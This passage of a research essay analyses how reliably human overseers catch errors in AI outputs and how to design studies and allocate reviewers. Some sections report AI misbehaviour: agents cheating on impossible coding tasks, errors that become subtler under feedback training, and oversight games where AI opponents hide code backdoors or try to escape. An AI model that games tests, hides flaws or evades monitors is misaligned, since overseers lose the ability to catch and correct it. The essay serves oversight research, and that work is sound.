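Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. In 399 conversations, participants who ended with the correct answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants had not talked to the model. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can be more accurate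 than either the person or the model alone, but it stops working as oversight once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

The turn counts fit this explanation but do not establish it. People probably ask more questions about hard items, just as they take longer over close decisions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every extra turn helped. Separating the effect of extra turns from the effect of difficulty would require an estimate of each item's difficulty. On QuALITY, a test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy.

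Recchia and colleagues had also run a preliminary experiment, which the extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes in full. They recruited 192 people online, gave each of them four two-choice questions on the same subjects as before, and let them talk to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

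| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments helped people on the questions the model got wrong. It also made them less inclined to accept the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities were less accurate overall. The arguments may therefore have changed how readily people accepted the model's answers more than how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. A possible bonus of £6 for good questioning had no significant effect.

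Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that many of these correct answers did not come from detecting an error. In 20 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the participant had clicked the wrong button, already known the answer, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. Counting only these 40 cases, the catch rate was 21%.

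On average, only about four people answered each question, and every conversation was different, so the data are unsuitable for estimating how hard any particular output is to judge.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in what they were judging, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested people with relevant training. In that study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The reference answers came from a public collection of heart recordings with expert diagnoses.

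The participants learned that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers edited its advice by hand so that the advice was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the system's advice before classifying a recording. The others had to commit to their own answer first and could then change it. The researchers expected this technique, called *cognitive forcing*, to protect people from following bad advice.

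It did not. Average accuracy over both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, while those who gave their own answer first were right 52% of the time. All the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two options, so these figures are also the shares of bad advice that each group rejected.

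In the group that answered first, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but final answers were worse, so some participants must have abandoned a right answer. Their confidence in their own answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

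Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so fatigue and habit could also explain part of the decline. The last block combined completely wrong advice with mismatched pictures, and their effects cannot be separated. The system also gave only a one-word verdict, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasive explanations.

Even so, these data are public and unusually useful for studying difficulty. All 48 participants judged each of the 20 recordings that came with wrong advice, and 24 of them also answered before seeing the advice. A difficulty model could use those earlier answers to estimate how hard each recording is without advice, then estimate how much wrong advice lowers the chance of a correct answer. That would distinguish recordings that are hard to hear from those where the advice is hard to resist.

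Experts can fail differently from these participants. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When its developers planted errors in the system's output, experts marked 44% of them as wrong, along with 10% of the correct outputs. These rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.1 and a fairly strong bias towards approval. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output, so even the errors they missed had little effect on their ratings. They were better at resisting bad advice than at reporting it, but an organisation that uses experts' reports to correct an AI system needs them to do both.

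### Reviewing what an agent did

A computer-use agent operates a web browser and other software for its user. Checking its work can mean reading a long record of clicks, screenshots and explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that lets users inspect and correct its steps.

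In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total.

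The next study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Many who approved a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

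These results don't establish that the specification works best, because each summary came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. A single task with an unusually subtle error could account for much of the gap. Item difficulty models are meant to solve this problem, but they can do so only if the same items appear with different summaries.

The last study fixed this. Twelve new participants each judged eight GPT-5 answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each answer. They saw four answers with the ordinary interface and four with a new one built around the specification. Each answer appeared with both interfaces across participants. Reference answers came from AssistantBench, a set of web tasks with known solutions.

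| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two verdicts out of 48. The average confidence scores that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The entire gain came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. The new interface therefore had no measured effect on how many errors participants caught, but it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

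The higher confidence might come from the green ticks that the new interface showed next to requirements marked as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong. With so few participants, the estimates are imprecise, and error detection could still have improved modestly.

Settling on a reference answer for these tasks can also be hard. The aquarium's prices varied by day and were lower for state residents. Some participants wanted an average price and others wanted the highest one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working. Someone must decide which assumptions are acceptable before a difficulty model can use such a task.

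### Finding the right error

An overseer who rejects a flawed output for the wrong reason still gives a correct verdict, but it may not help anyone repair the output, and the overseer may misjudge the next output. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for testing whether overseers find the actual error. It contains long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and experts either confirmed that each answer was correct or marked its errors.

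The collection includes 222 answers to medical exam questions and 382 to graduate-level science questions that the researchers consider reliable enough to use. Experts marked individual sentences in the sets on law, surgery and Lojban, including more than 4,000 in the reliable sets. In one of the programming sets, every item is an argument that has the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentifies the bug, so an overseer who checks only the verdict would approve all of them.

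So far, Recchia and colleagues have mostly used the collection to test AI models, comparing them with a human clinician on the medical answers. The collection therefore supplies reference answers rather than evidence about overseers. To estimate how hard the answers are to judge, a researcher could give them to a panel of people and ask them to mark the error in each.

The selection of items would affect the results. Some of the flawed answers are a model's own mistakes on questions chosen because models got them wrong, while others contain errors that experts wrote or that a model introduced on request. The researchers also left out sentences on which most experts could not agree, which makes the reference answers more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hardest items to judge.

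### Solo and collaborative ability

Two research groups have fitted item response models to data from people working with AI, but neither modelled error detection. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions both alone and with an AI assistant. Its model gives each person a *solo ability* and a separate *collaborative ability*, and accounts for question difficulty.

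People did 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points better with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People with low solo ability gained the most, but those with high ability still did best. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, add that a statistical model with separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one ability. Skill at inferring what others know and think predicted collaborative ability but not solo ability.

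These results seem more optimistic than those of Recchia and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Riedl and Weidmann compared people who had AI help with people working alone, and a person can improve a great deal on working alone simply by accepting the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues also compared people who had AI help with the AI model alone. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

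Riedl and Rosas argue that accepting the AI's answers cannot explain all of the improvement, because people also did better with AI on questions that it could not solve alone. People's gains on those questions had a correlation of 0.80 with their gains on the others. But a model that fails a question when asked directly may still answer it correctly in conversation, as GPT-3.5 did in 20 of the cases that Recchia and colleagues examined. Some of the gain on those questions could therefore come from accepting the model's answer.

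The main limitation for oversight is that collaborative ability measures whether a person and an AI system reach the right answer together. Someone might have high collaborative ability because they write clear questions, even if they rarely notice mistakes in the replies. The model also assigns difficulty to each question rather than to a particular AI output, because everyone had a different conversation. Of two people who received the same question, one may have had to judge a correct explanation and the other a subtly wrong one.

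*ChatBench* collected 7,336 conversations about 396 questions and found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people would be when they used it. The dataset has about 18 conversations per question, which might be enough to estimate roughly how hard each question is to answer with AI help. To estimate how hard the model's answers are to judge, researchers would have to find conversations in which the model made the same error and check whether people noticed it.

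Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, used IRT to model how able people believe an AI teammate to be. They asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI system.

Workers who never learned the real scores expected an AI teammate to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and a human teammate by only 0.8. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were as accurate as the human teammates. People also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one type of problem to another.

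These expectations could help explain *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI output when it is wrong. A reviewer who believes that a system is equally good at everything has no reason to check more carefully where it is weak. But Kelly and colleagues asked workers to estimate total scores, and the workers did not review any of their teammate's individual answers. The model therefore describes people's beliefs about an AI system's ability, but a reliability map needs to describe how often they detect its errors. A useful study would measure both and test whether people miss more errors on tasks where they overestimate the system.

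### What the existing data could support

A search in December 2026 found no study that estimates item difficulty for people overseeing current AI systems using independent reference answers, although one may exist. The experiments above are close enough to this design that researchers could reanalyse some of their data. The table shows how many wrong outputs or pieces of wrong advice people judged.

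| Experiment | Wrong outputs | People who judged each | Main obstacle to a difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 12 | 106 | Too few wrong answers to compare kinds of error |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | 20 | 48 | Half of the wrong advice came in the last block |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | 6 | 12 | Each summary had its own tasks |
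| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | 4 | 12 | Too few people and wrong answers |

The experiment on online research collected many verdicts on each wrong answer, but its 12 wrong answers are spread over four subjects. If participants missed the errors in surgery more often than those in contract law, two or three unusual questions could explain the difference. Adding participants would not resolve this, because they would judge the same few questions.

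### The smallest adequate study

The margin of error shows what a new study needs. Suppose it includes *m* flawed outputs of one kind, *n* people judge each of them, and *N* people take part in total. The estimates from Recchia and colleagues provide provisional values for how much items and people differ. If people catch about half of the flaws, the standard error of the typical difficulty, in logits, is roughly

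√((0.85² + 4/*n*) / *m* + 0.29² / *N*)

The 0.85² is the variation between items, 4/*n* is the uncertainty about each item's difficulty, and the last term comes from sampling a limited number of people. With 12 flawed outputs and 106 people who judge all of them, the catch rate for a typical item has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 40 flawed outputs, 60 people and 30 verdicts on each output, the margin falls to about 7 points, despite slightly fewer verdicts on flawed outputs (1,200 instead of 1,272). Doubling the number of people would barely reduce it further, so money is better spent on finding more flawed outputs than on recruiting more overseers.

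The study could start with 40 tasks of one kind, such as small code changes, and use two outputs from a current AI system for each task, one correct and one with a flaw that the system produced by itself. This pairing separates the difficulty of spotting the flaw from the difficulty of understanding the task. Tests, or experts with no other role in the study, would supply the reference answers. The researchers should report how many outputs they discarded because the experts disagreed.

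Sixty overseers who do this kind of review at work would each judge one randomly chosen output per task. Each output would receive about 30 verdicts, and any two overseers would share about 20 outputs, enough to compare the overseers on one scale. The catch rate for a single output would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the study could identify the hardest flaws but not rank them all.

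*Share of flawed outputs.* If half of the outputs are flawed, the study collects as many verdicts on flawed outputs as on correct ones, but it may overstate how many flaws people catch when flaws are rare. Another 60 overseers could judge the same tasks with only 10% of the outputs flawed. Each flaw would receive about six verdicts, too few to estimate its difficulty again, but the 240 verdicts on flaws together would measure the change in the overall catch rate to within about 7 points. Both groups should start with practice items that have the same share of flaws as their main set, and be told whether they judged them correctly, so that they know roughly how many flaws to expect.

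*Time limits.* Researchers could give each overseer up to two minutes per output for a random half of the outputs and up to eight minutes per output for the rest, to test whether extra time improves accuracy. The right limits depend on the task, so researchers should run a small pilot to check that eight minutes is enough for a competent person to find most of the flaws.

Overseers should approve or reject each output, state their confidence, and mark the flaw if they reject it. The analysis could then count a flaw as caught only if the overseer marked it. Otherwise, a study could count rejections made for the wrong reason as catches, the same mistake as taking the 37.5% catch rate in the GPT-3.5 conversations at face value.

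With 120 people each judging 40 outputs, the study would collect 4,800 verdicts in at most 400 hours of reviewing, compared with about 1,700 hours for the online research in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. It would suit a Rasch model that gives flawed and sound outputs separate difficulties, without a guessing floor, but would be too small to estimate each item's discrimination with any confidence. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that item response models can distort conclusions when the test takers are few or unusually distributed, though their test takers were AI models.

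All of this would cover only a small part of a reliability map, for one kind of output, one group of overseers and two time limits. Each new kind of output would need about 40 new flawed examples. Finding and verifying them may well cost more than paying the overseers, particularly if the AI system rarely makes mistakes or only a few experts can recognise its mistakes.

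## Whether difficulty estimates hold for small samples, new tasks and stronger systems

The study proposed above needs 120 overseers, but many organisations have only ten or twenty people who can review a given kind of output. By the time they finish a test, the AI system may have a successor, or its users may have given it new kinds of work.

### Simulations with few test takers

In a simulation, researchers set the true abilities and difficulties themselves, so they can check whether a statistical method recovers them. Jiang and colleagues simulated conditions typical of AI evaluation, with few test takers, many items, and skewed or clustered abilities. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three IRT models. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 combinations of conditions.

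Two of the methods are long established. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large sample of plausible values. The other two, variational inference and a neural network method, use approximations that handle large datasets better. Jiang and colleagues found that the long-established methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The other two did run, but their estimates of item properties and their rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

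Twenty overseers judging 80 outputs produce only 1,600 verdicts, few enough for the slower methods. But twenty is still a small number of test takers, and their abilities may well form clusters, such as a few specialists and many generalists.

Discrimination estimates are usually the first to become unreliable. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted IRT models to 15 AI models. The one-parameter model, equivalent to the Rasch model, preserved their ranking exactly. The 2PL model did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. With a discrimination of 1, a test taker of ability 11.1 would make about one mistake in 66,000 items of difficulty 0. The ranking still barely changed, so an organisation that checked only the ranking might not notice that the estimates were useless for a reliability map.

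Even a hundred test takers may be too few to estimate discrimination reliably. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split 192 language models into halves and fitted a 2PL model to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other, where the items kept 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination on two safety benchmarks. Adding priors that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. For scores with several categories, Ikeda (2026), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements*, recommends at least 1,000 people for precise estimates of discrimination.

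*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) is closer to oversight because it studied 17 AI models marking students' answers. Estimates of each model's grading ability hardly changed between two halves of the answers. Estimates of how hard each answer was to mark changed more between two halves of the models, but were still moderately to strongly stable.

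Statistical theory predicts this pattern. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) simulated between 25 and 1,000 test takers and found that uncertainty about items shrank with the square root of the number of test takers, while uncertainty about abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. An organisation with few overseers can therefore learn a lot about each person by giving everyone more items, but it learns little about any single item.

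### What ten or twenty overseers can establish

The table applies the margin-of-error formula from the previous section to 40 flawed outputs of one kind, assuming that every overseer judges all of them and catches about half. Margins are in percentage points. The last two columns assume different standard deviations for overseer ability. One uses 0.29 logits, from Recchia and colleagues' data, and the other uses 1 logit, a more pessimistic guess.

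| Overseers | One output's catch rate | Typical catch rate, abilities vary by 0.29 | Typical catch rate, abilities vary by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 | ±9 | ±18 |
| 20 | ±22 | ±8 | ±13 |
| 60 | ±13 | ±7 | ±9 |

Ten people can therefore give a useful estimate for a kind of output, even though their estimates for individual outputs are very rough. An organisation that only wants to know about the ten people it employs doesn't have to generalise to other overseers, and the margin is about 8 points in either case.

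Small panels also produce unusable difficulty estimates for some hard items. If each of ten overseers has a 20% chance of catching the flaw in an output, there is an 11% chance that all ten will miss it, which would happen with about four of 40 such outputs. The Rasch model then gives those outputs an infinite difficulty unless the analyst adds a prior assumption about how hard outputs usually are.

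These calculations treat the overseers as independent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 models from a public leaderboard came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Twenty reviewers who took the same training course may be similarly redundant. If their errors on an item have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction is

effective number of overseers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.1)

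Twenty overseers then provide as much information about the item as seven independent ones. The effective number never exceeds ten, however many people the organisation adds from the same course.

An organisation could try to get more information from each person by asking for a probability instead of a verdict. Takayama and Shimizu simulated this, starting with 100 test takers who gave right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 who gave probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 who gave right-or-wrong answers. But the researchers had chosen probabilities that varied less than verdicts and, on average, matched the true chance of a correct answer. An overseer who is always right but only ever 70% sure would break the second assumption, and would get a perfect score from verdicts but a mediocre one from probabilities. In the researchers' real data, 22 models similarly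 tended to get higher ability estimates from right-or-wrong scores than from probabilities. An organisation that collects both should check that they agree before putting them on one scale.

### Whether one scale is enough

The Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models use one number for a person's ability on every item. Suppose an overseer has an ability of 2 on code and −1 on contracts. On items of difficulty 0, this person judges 88% of code outputs and 27% of contracts correctly. A model with a single ability, fitted to an equal mix of the two, would predict 57% for both.

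Some items require two abilities at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls two abilities compensatory if one can make up for a lack of the other, as when we recognise a person by voice because the picture is blurred. Programming and medical ability may not compensate for each other when someone checks medical software. For example, an overseer with a programming ability of 3 and a medical ability of −2 would have a 73% chance of judging an output of difficulty 0 correctly if the two abilities simply add. The chance would be 11% if the overseer had to pass separate programming and medical checks, each of difficulty 0.

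A direct test of whether one ability per person is enough is to estimate a separate ability for each kind of item and see whether this predicts held-out answers better. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried this with 172 language models on 22 datasets in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They measured prediction by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC on held-out answers was 0.83 with one ability per model and 0.87 with a separate ability per model for each dataset. They conclude that a single ability explains the answers well, but they also report that much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard, so a high AUC is weak evidence that one ability is enough.

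Another test is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations between scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the 134 models with complete scores on eight safety benchmarks. Their study tests AI models, not overseers. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01.

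The researchers chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. One version of the test kept three factors and another kept two. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly decide between these results, but both versions reject a single scale.

Strictness is the most relevant factor for oversight. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so ability on two of the harmful-request benchmarks correlated negatively with ability on a benchmark of harmless requests (−0.67 to −0.77). Overseers who tend to reject outputs would show the same pattern. This is another reason to estimate overseers' abilities on flawed and sound outputs separately, even if every output comes from one subject.

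Ten or twenty overseers are too few for a useful factor analysis. If 15 overseers' abilities on code and contracts have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the two skills could be unrelated or closely related. A small organisation should therefore start with separate map entries for code and contracts, and combine them only when it has enough data to justify it.

A difficulty scale can also fail within one subject. When Takayama and Shimizu analysed answers from more than 6,500 AI models, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that more able models were estimated to be no more likely to answer them correctly. If the same is true of reviewers judging hard outputs, choosing the most able reviewer would not help.

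### Predicting difficulty from content

All the estimates so far require people to judge an item before anyone knows how hard it is. Truong and colleagues avoid this with *amortised calibration*, which learns to predict difficulty from an item's content. It is called amortised because the work of collecting the first answers is spread over all later items.

The method starts with an existing language model, which converts each question into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding. Questions with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. A linear formula then gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

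predicted difficulty = constant + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆

The *x* values are the embedding and the *w* values are the weights. The procedure chooses weights that make the recorded answers as likely as possible under the Rasch model. These weights can then be used to estimate a new question's difficulty before anyone answers it. On held-out data, these predictions worked about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question.

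Truong and colleagues learned the weights from 217,268 questions. An oversight study with 40 flawed outputs could not estimate 4,096 weights reliably, so it would have to use a few features instead, such as the length of a code change or the number of files it affects.

Predicting difficulty from embeddings has a further problem in oversight, because a correct program and a copy with one wrong character have almost the same embedding but give the reviewer different tasks. The reviewer has to recognise that nothing is wrong with the first and find the mistake in the second. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether the program is correct, so a predictor can at most estimate how hard a certain kind of flaw would be to notice in an output like it.

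Results from education suggest caution when predicting how hard people will find a question. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) notes that predictions made directly from a question's text correlate only weakly with how hard real students find it, because difficulty depends on who is answering. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that AI models imitating students preserve some of the order of difficulty but tend to make questions look too easy and too similar to one another. Using such estimates for oversight would make the hardest outputs look safer to review than they are.

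Predictions are least secure for items unlike those that people have already judged. Suppose that an organisation predicts difficulty from one feature, using 40 judged outputs, and that actual difficulties lie about 0.85 logits from the fitted line. The standard error of the prediction is 0.86 logits for an output that is average on that feature and 0.95 for one three standard deviations above average. This calculation assumes that the line continues straight, so the real error could be larger. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

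Truong and colleagues chose their held-out answers at random, which mostly tests predictions for questions like those already seen. An organisation could make the test harder by leaving out its longest or newest outputs, fitting the formula to the rest and checking its predictions for the outputs left out. This still requires reference answers. Predictions would be most valuable for outputs that are too hard for experts to check, but those predictions cannot be verified.

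### Errors that survive training

Training on human feedback may also change the outputs that people have to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen with AI agents that do alignment research, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research involves judgements that people get systematically wrong. Training rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so it discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss, and the remaining errors are harder to catch.

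Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test what the test is about.

The argument combines two claims. To see the difference, suppose that 10% of a system's outputs have an obvious flaw, which overseers catch 80% of the time, and another 10% have a subtle flaw, which they catch 20% of the time. Suppose also that training removes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often overseers catch it. The table compares the result if the removed flaws disappear with the result if half of the removed obvious flaws turn into subtle ones because the system has learned to make its mistakes look convincing.

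| | Before training | Flaws disappear | Half of the removed obvious flaws become subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an obvious flaw | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Outputs with a subtle flaw | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of flaws that overseers catch | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Outputs with a flaw that overseers miss | 10% | 6.8% | 10% |

In both cases, the catch rate falls even though the overseers are as good as before at spotting each kind of flaw. A map with a single entry for this system would overestimate how many flaws they catch. But a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because if the obvious flaws disappear, fewer bad outputs get through than before training. In this example, the number of missed flaws rises only if more than half of the removed obvious flaws become subtle.

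The more convincing wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are evidence that such a conversion can happen. It is much less clear how often it happens in current systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Developers also train models with signals other than human approval. If running a program reveals a bug, training can remove it even if no reviewer would have noticed it. The argument is therefore stronger for research conclusions and advice than for code with thorough tests.

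### Refreshing the estimates

An organisation can respond to this argument by planting new errors whenever the system changes. It could ask the new system to insert flaws that are hard to notice. The organisation could then confirm the flaws independently and measure how many its overseers catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for alignment research, in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. They also suggest using problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or completed research too recent for the agent to know the results.

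The new test should include some planted errors from the old one. Suppose overseers caught 50% of the old errors last year and catch 32% of the new ones now. If they still catch 50% of the old errors, the new ones are harder. If they now catch only 32% of the old errors too, the overseers or their working conditions have probably changed. The current overseers must not have seen the old errors before, or memory will raise their score.

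Updated difficulty estimates still depend on real flaws resembling the planted ones. If a system starts making a new kind of mistake, nobody will know to plant it.

Audits of approved outputs can show whether the refreshed estimates apply to real flaws. Suppose overseers review 10,000 outputs, correctly reject 100 as flawed and approve the rest. If they catch half of the flaws, the rate given in the map, about 100 flawed outputs remain among the 9,900 they approved, and a careful audit of 1,000 approvals should find about 10. If they catch only a fifth, the audit should find about 40. The auditors need an advantage over the original overseers, such as more time or access to test results.

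The organisation should also keep the planted errors and the audit results out of the system's training data. If developers train the system to avoid every flaw the audit finds, the remaining flaws will be those the audit also misses.

### Capability-gap curves

Planted errors measure oversight of systems that already exist. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how it will change as systems become more capable. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and give each a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

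P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The Elo model is the Rasch model in different units. The opponent's rating takes the place of difficulty, and 400 Elo points equal 2.30 logits. An overseer rated 400 points below the opponent wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then relate each player's skill at the game to its general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on AI models' answers. They assume that skill is flat below some minimum capability, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off. The low end is flat in the way that a toddler who gets slightly cleverer still can't play chess, and the high end is flat in the way that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't improve by getting cleverer.

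They found this shape in a simple counting game, with some deviations at the low end. They then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely, all with AI systems rather than people as overseers. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest opponent is 400 points above the initial overseer in general capability. The estimate allows for several stages, in which each successfully overseen system becomes the overseer of a stronger one, and uses the number of stages that gives the highest chance of success.

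| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among six players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
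| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseers improve, the opponent does not | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games assume that skill never levels off, so the evidence for the upper plateau comes mainly from the counting game. The researchers told the models to act as opponents rather than training them to. They acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight.

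The coding game gives some evidence on whether stronger systems make subtler errors. More capable attackers won more often because they were better at writing working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. This is mildly encouraging, but these models had not learned from an overseer's approval, the mechanism that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Many of the backdoors were also obvious to people.

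A capability-gap curve is useful for thinking about future systems, which an item-level model can't describe until they produce outputs. But it gives each opponent one rating per game, so it leaves out how much that opponent's outputs differ in difficulty. Consider an overseer of ability 1 and two systems. All of system A's flawed outputs have difficulty 1. Half of system B's have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 4. The overseer catches 50% of the flaws from either system, so a capability-gap model would treat the systems as equal.

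If both systems improve and every flaw becomes one logit harder to spot, the catch rate falls to 27% for system A but only to 45% for system B. The overseer still catches most of system B's easy flaws and was already missing most of its hard ones. Predicting how much an increase in capability will lower the catch rate therefore requires item-level data.

An organisation could combine the two approaches by giving the same overseers a mixture of outputs from several generations of a system, without saying which output came from which. An item-level model could then estimate how the typical difficulty of each kind of flaw, and the spread around it, changed from one generation to the next. The results would be more relevant than those from the AI games because the overseers would be people. Predicting difficulty for the next generation would still be a guess, since three or four systems are too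 few to show where the trend changes. In Engels and colleagues' multi-stage scheme, the overseers become more capable at each stage, whereas a human panel may stay much the same while the systems improve.

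## Using difficulty estimates to allocate reviewers' effort

An organisation that knows roughly how often its overseers judge each kind of output correctly can use those estimates to decide which outputs they should review and how many people should judge each one.

### What extra reviewers buy

Suppose several people judge the same output independently and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority is right.

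| One person | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first theorem about such votes in 1785, using simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence.

When each person is right 80% of the time, adding four reviewers and taking a majority vote removes about 70% of the errors. When each is right 55% of the time, it removes less than a tenth of them, and the vote would need about 245 people to be right 94% of the time. At 40%, the vote adds errors. Extra reviewers are therefore worth adding only where people are already fairly reliable. Elsewhere, the organisation has to change its method. It could give reviewers better evidence, hire experts, break the judgement into easier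 parts or stop relying on the verdict.

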